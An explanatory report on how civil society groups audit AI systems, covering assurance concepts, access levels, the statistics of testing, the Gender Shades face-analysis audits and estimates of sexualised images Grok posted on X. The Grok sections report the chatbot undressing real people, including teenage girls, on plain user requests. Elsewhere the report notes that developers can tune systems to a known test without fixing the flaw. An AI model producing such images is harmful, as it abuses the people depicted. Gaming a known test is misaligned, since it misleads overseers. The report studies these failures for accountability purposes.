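# Civil society oversight of AI systems

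## Regulators, assurance providers and civil society organisations

Civil society organisations, such as charities, campaign groups, consumer bodies and nonprofit research groups, belong to neither government nor business and act for a public purpose. Some of them examine artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that build them, publish what they find, and press others to act on it. Regulators and assurance providers do related work. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information and impose penalties. In the United States, regulators include state attorneys general. An assurance provider is an organisation engaged to assess an AI system or a company and report a conclusion that others can rely on.

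The food trade has regulators, assurance providers and civil society organisations. A government inspector can enter a jam factory, take samples and stop production. A certifier, hired by the factory, checks the premises against a written standard, such as one for organic produce, and a factory that passes may print the seal on its jars. A consumer magazine can buy forty jars in shops and send them to a laboratory without anyone's permission. It may find that one brand contains a third less fruit than its label states. But the magazine never sees the cold store, cannot order a recall, and knows little about the jars it did not buy.

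Most third-party assessments of AI today rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for regular audits with deep access to company secrets. By contrast, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other older fields, and found that every one gave the auditor some way to see confidential information.

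A regulator can compel a company to answer questions, and a company gives its assurance provider access. A civil society group usually has neither that power nor that access, so the main question is how its work can count as assurance.

### What civil society groups do

The European Commission once invited comments on its plans for AI rules, and governments, agencies, businesses and nonprofits sent in position papers. The Welsh research institute WISERD analysed 400 of them, and in WISERD's *Civil society perspectives on AI in the EU* the foremost theme is civil society's role as a critical watchdog. In practice the watchdogs do quite different things:

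- They test systems, feeding in inputs of their own choosing and recording what comes out.
- They count harms, estimating how many bad outputs or incidents have already reached the public.
- They grade companies against a list of criteria and publish the marks.
- They check promises, comparing what a company did with what it (or the law) said it would do.
- They complain to regulators, handing their evidence to a body that can demand more.
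- They sue, or back people who do, and ask a court for a remedy.
- They take part in drafting rules, by sending comments or by sitting in the meetings.

Several forms of oversight require no access to a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores, criterion by criterion, the documents in which AI companies say how they will assess and handle severe risks. One company's document scored 0% for evidence that its checks were good enough, because it offered none, and 10% for stating its assumptions. These scores apply only to the document, so the company could have excellent unpublished evidence and still get zero, or write a fine document and ignore it.

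### What counts as assurance, and what counts as an audit

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and their critics, defines AI assurance in its white paper *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Resaro, a testing company that co-published the paper, extends the definition to components and development practices, so assurance can also cover how a developer works. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* had already used the same three verbs in 2024, and traced the word "assurance" to accountancy.

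Accountants use the word "assurance" in a stricter sense. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, defines it as work in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to state a conclusion about how something measures up against set criteria. The conclusion has to increase the confidence of people other than those responsible for what is being assessed. Assurance can be *reasonable* or *limited*. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the result. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement.

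The Partnership on AI counts independent civil society researchers among possible assurance providers, alongside firms that charge a fee. On that reading, a charity that tests a chatbot is already providing assurance by definition, without any examination of its work. It seems more useful to ask whether the work meets the accountants' requirements of evidence, criteria, and a conclusion that somebody outside the company can safely rely on.

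An audit is an assessment against a stated standard. The developer conducts a first-party audit itself, its customer or contractor conducts a second-party audit, and an independent body conducts a third-party audit. Writers disagree about where civil society fits. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call an audit third-party when the auditor has no contract with the developer, which includes audits by nonprofits, journalists and affected communities. Raji and colleagues describe a third-party auditor as someone engaged for the job, typically under standards set beforehand. They credit nonprofits and reporters with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems but note that these efforts are "not conventionally considered audits". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter still, requiring formal access to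 the system and a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) proposes a separate name, "black box audits", for work by outsiders who see only what a customer sees.

A third-party audit should probably require a stated standard. A nonprofit that publishes its criteria and then measures a product against them has done such an audit, whether or not it was invited. Looking for problems without set criteria is a different activity, though it may be just as valuable. Hartmann and colleagues point out that compliance checks test whether a system meets a specification, while researchers and civil society groups try to prevent or uncover harm, including harm that no specification covers.

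Auditors with the same label can also differ in how independent they are. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue hired an auditing company and released the report only under a legal agreement, and readers could not tell how much HireVue had influenced the wording. Academic researchers who audited pymetrics published their contract, protocol and budget. Pymetrics paid their university before they delivered any results, and could edit the findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still complained of a conflict of interest.

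### What outside and inside access can establish

Outside access is limited to what any member of the public or ordinary user can see, while inside access extends to a company's non-public models, records, staff or systems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divide access into finer categories. The table combines their schemes, and only its first row is outside access.

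| What the assessor has | What the assessor can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | Use it as a customer does | How the product, with its safeguards on, behaved on the inputs tried |
| Black-box access before release | Query unreleased versions, sometimes with safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing holds it back, in time to affect the release |
| Grey-box access | Read some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word; sometimes train the model further | Steadier estimates of how often a behaviour occurs; abilities that ordinary questions leave hidden |
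| White-box access | Inspect and alter the model's internal computation | Failures that querying alone would miss; some of the causes of a behaviour |
| "Outside-the-box" access | Read training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Where a fault came from; whether the company described its own tests accurately |

Testing a product through public access, as in the first row, reveals less than it may seem to. If a public chatbot declines to explain a cyberattack, the user cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Charnock and colleagues note that query limits can keep samples too small for reliable statistics. This testing also happens only after the product's release. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows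 the test can correct the system's answers to it without fixing the flaw. Nor can testing the public product reveal a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, or how well the company guards its models against theft.

There is still a good case for auditing AI systems from the outside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats querying the system as the minimum any audit needs, because the answers are concrete evidence about the actual system. An assessor can ask a model the same question a thousand times, which would be impractical with a human hiring manager, and can repeat the test after the developer has rebuilt the model. When the concern is how a product affects its users, the released product is the right thing to examine, and the source code alone would be less useful.

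The three kinds of overseer also don't correspond exactly to the rows. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by the access they actually obtain, and its standard example of an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs is a regulator who arrives after an incident. The Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* reports that hired assessors also face barriers to getting the systems and documents they need. Time can be short as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had about a week.

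### Finding fault and giving assurance

An assessor needs one example that others can reproduce to show that a system does something harmful, but showing that it doesn't requires a claim about all the inputs that nobody tried. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore concludes that a score of 99.9% on a safety test is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Better access to the system reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

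How serious this is depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times. The chance that *n* tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1,000 tests and a fault that occurs once in 100 answers, that chance is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result almost rules out the fault. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 answers, the chance is 99%, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. Yet a service that gives 100 million answers a day would still produce about 1,000 harmful ones.

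Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a threshold harm rate above which a clean result on a test of modest size is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Below that threshold, no test set of feasible size gives the required evidence of safety. The threshold is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so ten times as many tests can detect faults about a tenth as common. The tests have to be roughly independent, so a thousand rewordings of one question count as far fewer than a thousand tests. Kaur extends the result to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the procedure distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one, so an attack that works on every model is poor evidence about any particular one.

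Outsiders can do more than find fault. A consumer group that asks an AI product a thousand varied questions can give real assurance about common failures in the version the public uses. This is close to what accountants call limited assurance, in which reviewers describe the checks they made and report that no problems came to their attention. The value of that report depends on how likely the checks were to catch a problem, so readers need to know this too. The group cannot give such assurance about rare catastrophic failures, and an evaluator inside the company who merely asks more questions would also struggle to do so.

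A finding that an AI system gave one bad answer doesn't show how often the system gives such answers, or whether a rival product is worse. The finding may still be useful to a regulator or a court, even if it gives nobody any assurance. This use falls under AI accountability, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* defines as holding organisations answerable for the risks and harms of their systems, a process that relies heavily on assurance but is broader than it.

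### Five questions to ask of any case

How far others can rely on a piece of civil society work, and for what purpose, depends on the answers to five questions.

1. *What could the group see?* A conclusion should reach no further than the access behind it. A test of a public app supports a claim about that app, in the version the group used, and not about the company's security or its unreleased models.

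2. *What standard did it use?* The standard may be a law, a company's own promise or a list that the group drew up itself. Bogen recommends that evaluators say before the test which results would cause concern, because otherwise they have too much room to explain the results away afterwards.

3. *Who paid?* The Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* makes the point that assessors must themselves earn trust. An auditor who hopes for more work from a company may soften the findings. A group that refuses company money has to find some elsewhere, and its donors may have views too. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, an essay that calls civil society a "counterpower" in AI governance, count sustainable resources among the things it still needs, along with comparable methods and alliances with regulators.

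4. *Who acted?* A group without legal powers depends on a regulator, a judge, a legislator, a customer or the company itself to do something with its findings. Raji and colleagues credit outside scrutiny of algorithms with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and recalls or redesigns of the systems concerned, and each of those took somebody else's decision.

5. *What changed?* A repaired product is worth more than a promise to repair it, and a change that follows a report may have had other causes. Companies can also turn a critic's method to their own use. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by the American Civil Liberties Union's method of measuring accuracy. As Raji and colleagues observe, that left untouched the legal and ethical objections to how it had obtained the faces.

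## Testing face analysis software: Gender Shades and its repeat test

In 2018 two researchers showed that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made most of its mistakes on women with dark skin. Within seven months all three companies they named had released better versions. A follow-up study tested those versions alongside products from two companies the first study had not named. Few people have measured what a public audit of AI changed, so these two studies are important evidence on whether naming a company improves its product.

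Joy Buolamwini, one of the two researchers, was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told a committee of the US House of Representatives that face analysis software had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. After that experience she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which combines research on biased AI with campaigning.

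### The 2018 audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that classifies a face in a single photograph as "female" or "male". The paper's acknowledgements list no funder. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the audited companies.

Existing test sets were unsuitable because most of the people in them had light skin: 79.6% in IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% in Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which all have a high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The study used skin type instead of race because racial categories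 differ between countries and skin can vary widely within one category.

In April and May 2017 the researchers sent the portraits to services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They had the same outside access to these services as any software developer. They judged the products by comparing how often each was wrong about each group, and set no pass mark.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
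|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product identified gender correctly for 93.7% of the faces in the Gender Shades test set, but darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people and about 70% of the mistakes. The set contained about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. Multiplying each group's size by its error rate gives roughly 56, 19, 5 and 0 mistakes, or 80 in all.

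A less balanced test set would have hidden this even more. In IJB-A, 4.4% of the people are darker-skinned women and 59.4% are lighter-skinned men. With the same four error rates, Microsoft's software would be 97.8% accurate overall on that mix, but would still misclassify one in five darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photograph quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and covered the widest range of skin types. Among these, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. The researchers left open whether skin colour itself was the cause, because it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

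### The repeat test

The researchers followed a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw warns the maker before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper without company names. The names became public in February 2018, first in the *New York Times*. Naming several rivals together put competitive pressure on each, the same pressure that company scorecards rely on. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

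In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions of the software in August 2018. They added Amazon, whose Rekognition software police were using, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to the first study.

| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Error on darker women, May 2017 | Error on darker women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
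|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Kairos and Amazon made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Their results were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, and Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit had motivated those companies to fix their products.

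### Did publicity cause the improvement?

The "not tested" cells in the table seriously weaken that conclusion. Without 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, nobody can tell whether their products had been improving at the same rate from a worse start, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. The companies also weren't a random sample. Microsoft and IBM were included in the first study partly because of their large market shares, and Amazon was included in the second because of its police customers. Kairos had read the first study and taken it seriously, so it isn't a clean example of a company the publicity hadn't reached. Buolamwini also co-wrote both papers, so she was measuring the effect of her own work.

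Ordinary product updates, with no special attention to darker women, could explain much of the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini stress that the error rate fell furthest for darker women, but that rate also started highest, while the products were already almost perfect on lighter men. The drop is less striking as a proportion, since IBM's error rate on darker women roughly halved while its error rate on all faces fell by nearly two-thirds. Both of Microsoft's rates fell by a little over 90%.

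The companies' own announcements are the best evidence that publicity had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and Microsoft described changing its training photographs and its tests so that the product would work equally well across skin tones. A company under criticism has a reason to present a planned upgrade as a response, and IBM's 66 days are short enough that some of the work may have begun before the company received the paper. Still, the audit probably had some influence on what these teams chose to fix.

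The companies may also have tuned their software to the known test. The researchers had not released the portraits by August 2018, but the paper gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild the set, and IBM made its own version. Later tests on other photographs are therefore more informative.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on pictures of 80 celebrities. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, was 19.1 percentage points less accurate on darker women than on lighter men. The largest gap between any two groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, so their improvement was not limited to pictures of parliamentarians. Celebrities are an easy case, however, because all three products could also name famous people, which suggests that the companies had plenty of pictures of them.

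*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) used a harder test of about 127,000 police-style mugshots. Microsoft's product misclassified the gender of 3.7% of African-American women and 0.2% of white men, and Amazon's misclassified 7.1% and 0.5%. These rates are far below those of 2017 and 2018, but the gap remained. On the original parliamentarians, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was only 3.3%, less than half its rate for African-American women in the mugshots. Qiu and colleagues warn that companies may by then have trained their products on the parliamentarians' portraits, which would make the products look more accurate on the old test than they really are.

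Amazon's improvement is also hard to date. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that Buolamwini emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. Amazon released a major update that November, two months before the follow-up study came out in January 2019. The update therefore could not have been a response to the published numbers, though a private warning could have prompted it.

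*Saving Face* suggests that audits may push companies to fix only the task that the auditors tested. When the products estimated people's ages, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Clarifai's gap was only 11 points and all three products estimated age poorly. Still, it shows that fixing gender classification had not fixed the rest of the software.

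Publicity probably changed priorities at IBM and Microsoft, but it is unknown how much sooner the repairs came because of it. A comparison of only five companies, two of which have no baseline results, can't answer that question.

### Amazon's objections and Buolamwini's reply

Amazon disputed the second study at length, while Megvii said little in English about either. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, objected that the study had tested facial analysis rather than facial recognition. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as gender or a smile from one picture. Facial recognition, which police use to look for suspects, compares pictures to decide whether they show the same person. Wood also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version and had not stated a confidence threshold,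 the level of certainty below which a user ignores the software's answer. Amazon advised police to use a threshold of 99%. Its own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, likewise argued that ignoring confidence levels had overstated the problem.

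Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's reply to Amazon. She wrote that software can be confident and wrong, that customers often keep the default settings or old versions, and that Amazon had published too little about its test faces for anyone to check its result. She added that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. A sheriff's office in Washington County, one of Amazon's police customers, then told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." About 45 AI researchers supported her in an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

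Confidence thresholds greatly affect measured error rates. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker women from its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. The figures differ because IBM counted only answers above 99% confidence. A threshold lowers the measured error rate by leaving out the faces that are hard to classify. In the 2018 audit, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker women, so they would most often be left without an answer.

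Amazon was right that a gender classification test reveals little about how well software matches faces. The *New York Times* had headlined its story on the first study "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", a claim the study had not tested. Qiu and colleagues found that a photograph with the wrong gender label was, on the whole, less likely to produce a false match. Separate evidence did justify the broader worry that face recognition works less well for some groups. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested 189 face recognition algorithms. They produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African-American women often had the highest rates.

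### Official tests and police use up to 2026

In her 2019 testimony, Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption of face recognition until rules were in place, and she argued that even accurate tools are open to abuse. Civil rights groups and Amazon shareholders cited the audit in letters, as did Kamala Harris, then a senator. San Francisco banned city agencies from using the technology in May 2019. In June 2020, during nationwide protests for racial equality, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law existed. The audit had helped make the companies' decisions more likely, but the protests are the more obvious reason for their timing.

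Other suppliers remained, and official testing continued. In *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, Singal (2026) reports that the leading products are now close in accuracy when searching a large set of photographs for one face, which is how police usually look for a suspect. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persist in NIST's latest tests of one-to-one matching.

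Many recent failures are failures of police procedure. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes how police in Jacksonville made wrongful arrests after treating the software's suggestions as sufficient grounds. CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition, reports in *Biometrics* (2026) that New York police ran about 26,000 searches and skipped a supervisor's check in a third of them. London's Metropolitan Police is testing face recognition on officers' phones. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) cites research connected with that pilot in which Black women had the highest false match rate, 9.9%.

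Some campaigners no longer argue mainly about accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it makes no mistakes (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

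## Counting the sexualised images made by Grok

In January 2026 several groups studied Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, by sampling pictures it had already made for the public and estimating how many were sexualised. The audits of face analysis software had instead used photographs that the researchers picked. The best-known estimate for Grok, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). CCDH is a nonprofit that researches and campaigns against online hate and disinformation, with funding from charitable foundations and individual donors.

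### What happened on X

Grok has an account on X (formerly Twitter), the social network owned by xAI. Users could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. A new feature in late December 2025 let users edit any picture on X with one click, and many asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before.

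AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, published the first large analysis. It relies on grants from the Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% of the mentions were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the user mentioning Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all mentions were requests for an image. In several cases, a teenage girl had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, other users then asked Grok to sexualise her, and Grok complied.

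Musk said on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which puts the responsibility on users. AI Forensics answered in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that users had not needed any trick to get past the safeguards. Plain requests worked, so xAI could have foreseen the misuse.

### How CCDH reached 3 million

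CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool judged 12,995 of the sampled images to be photorealistic sexualised images of people, and 101 of these appeared to show children. CCDH's published totals imply that Grok posted about 4.62 million images, so each sampled image represents about 231 on X. Scaling up the sample gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,300 that appear to show children.

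Another random sample of 20,000 images would have given slightly different counts. If a share *p* of the *n* images in a sample is sexualised, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20,000, the margin is 0.66 percentage points either way, or about 31,000 images in the full set.

| | Found in the sample | Share of the sample | CCDH's estimate for X | 95% range from sampling error alone |
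|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Those that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | about 19,000 to 28,000 |

The margin of error is about 1% for the total but about 20% for children. The precision of an estimate of something rare depends on the number of cases found, however large the sample is. The standard error of a small count is roughly its square root, which for 101 is about 10. CCDH's figure of 23,338 for children is therefore more precise than the sample can support, and a range of 19,000 to 28,000 would have been fairer.

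### Classifier error and the definition of "sexualised"

Sampling error is the smallest of the uncertainties in the 3 million. CCDH gives its AI tool an F1 score of 95%, and Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies the tool as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall (*R*), the share of sexualised images that the tool flags:

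F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The true number of sexualised images is the number flagged multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If both are 95%, the false alarms and the misses cancel out and the estimate stays at 3 million. But an F1 of 95% is also consistent with perfect recall and 90.5% precision, which would make the true figure 2.72 million, or with perfect precision and 90.5% recall, which would make it 3.32 million. Classifier error could therefore make the estimate wrong by about 300,000 in either direction. This is ten times the sampling error, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

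For the images of children, CCDH's researchers also checked flagged images by eye to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. This check was essential because a tool that wrongly flagged one image in 200 would raise about 100 false alarms in a sample of 20,000, as many as the images of children CCDH found. The figure for children is probably still too low by CCDH's own definition, because the check could not find children the tool had missed and CCDH left out people who might have been either 17 or 19.

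CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. CCDH did not collect the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether Grok had altered a real photograph or invented a person, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person shown had agreed. CCDH's figure of 3 million estimates how many sexualised images Grok posted. The number of people whom Grok undressed against their will remains unknown.

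CCDH set out these limits in its report, but other publications soon omitted them. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary, calls all 3 million images non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH did not assess how many of the images it counted were illegal, and some showed children in swimwear.

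### Comparison with two other estimates

The *New York Times* and AI Forensics worked from separate collections of images and used different AI models.

| | CCDH | *New York Times* | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000, random sample | 525,000 | 20,000, collected without a content filter |
| Dates of the images | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
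| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total on X | 3 million in 11 days | 1.8 million in nine days | None given |

The estimates are closer than they appear from their headlines. In AI Forensics' collection, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women. Images of women in minimal attire therefore made up about 43% of the collection, close to the *Times*'s 41%. If women also made up 81% of CCDH's sexualised images, they would account for 53% of everything Grok posted. That is well above the other two figures, so including men and children explains only part of the difference. CCDH's wider definition may explain some of the rest, and the *Times* described its own estimate as conservative. All three sets of results support the claim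 that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images of women in less than two weeks. The choice between 1.8 million and 3 million depends largely on how broadly "sexualised" is defined.

The figures for children differ more. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images, about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger, in any kind of clothing. Bouchaud checked these by hand and identified 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the full sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. Chance cannot plausibly explain a threefold gap between two samples of 20,000, but AI Forensics' earlier dates and narrower definition might. At AI Forensics' rate, the 4.62 million images in CCDH's study would include about 7,000 of this kind. However, AI Forensics did not make this projection or present its collection as representative.

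X holds every image and every request, so it could produce a far better count than any of these. X and xAI did not respond when the *Times* asked for comment.

### Which steps could the evidence have caused?

Most of the dates below come from AI Forensics' policy brief. Ofcom is the United Kingdom's regulator for online safety.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation after two members of parliament raise the matter |
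| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its report; Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image-making on the site to paying users |
| By 12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia have blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
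| 22 January | CCDH and the *New York Times* publish their estimates |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

CCDH published its estimate after X's two restrictions, the two national blocks and Ofcom's decision to investigate, so the estimate caused none of them. The Commission opened its investigation four days after the estimate. That is little time to prepare a formal case, and the Commission had told X to preserve its records two weeks before the estimate. The estimate may have made the decision easier to defend, but the Commission would probably have investigated anyway.

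AI Forensics published early enough to have had some influence on what followed, but the problem was already public. Anyone with an X account could see the pictures. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) described the outcry two days before the group's report came out, and France had already acted. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom gave X until 9 January to respond, and X brought in its first restriction that day. The regulator's deadline is a more obvious reason for the timing than the nonprofit's report.

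The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse images online, has a better claim to have influenced Ofcom. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that the formal investigation came after the charity said Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children. Ofcom itself refers only to "widespread reports".

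The nonprofits' work was harder to replace after X announced its fixes. AI Forensics took new samples on 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X, down from about half. By then nearly all the users making images were paying subscribers, who had made only 22% of the images before the restriction, so this change in users may explain part of the fall. The group also found that the fixes did not cover Grok's own website and app. It analysed about 2,000 conversations from the website and app, most of which contained nudity or sexual acts, and passed material that might show minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French body that reports child abuse images. CCDH rechecked its 101 images of children, and Holyrood reports that 29 were still accessible on 15 January.

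### The European Commission, Ofcom and the ban on nudification tools

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" that their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children's rights, and to take measures to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For such a law, an estimate of scale is more useful than a collection of shocking examples, because the company's duty concerns risks across the whole service.

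The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites press reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A sample of public images could not have revealed the team's size, but a regulator can demand such records, which is one reason the formal investigations matter more than further counting.

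Regulators have been slow to reach decisions. At the start of December 2026, the European Commission had still not decided the case it opened more than ten months earlier. Ofcom had used its legal powers to collect a large amount of information from X but had not found that X broke the law. In October it narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some pornography on X remained visible to users who had not proved their age, which X fixed after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom noted that this fault was not directly connected with the reports about Grok. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and it promised a further update before the end of the year.

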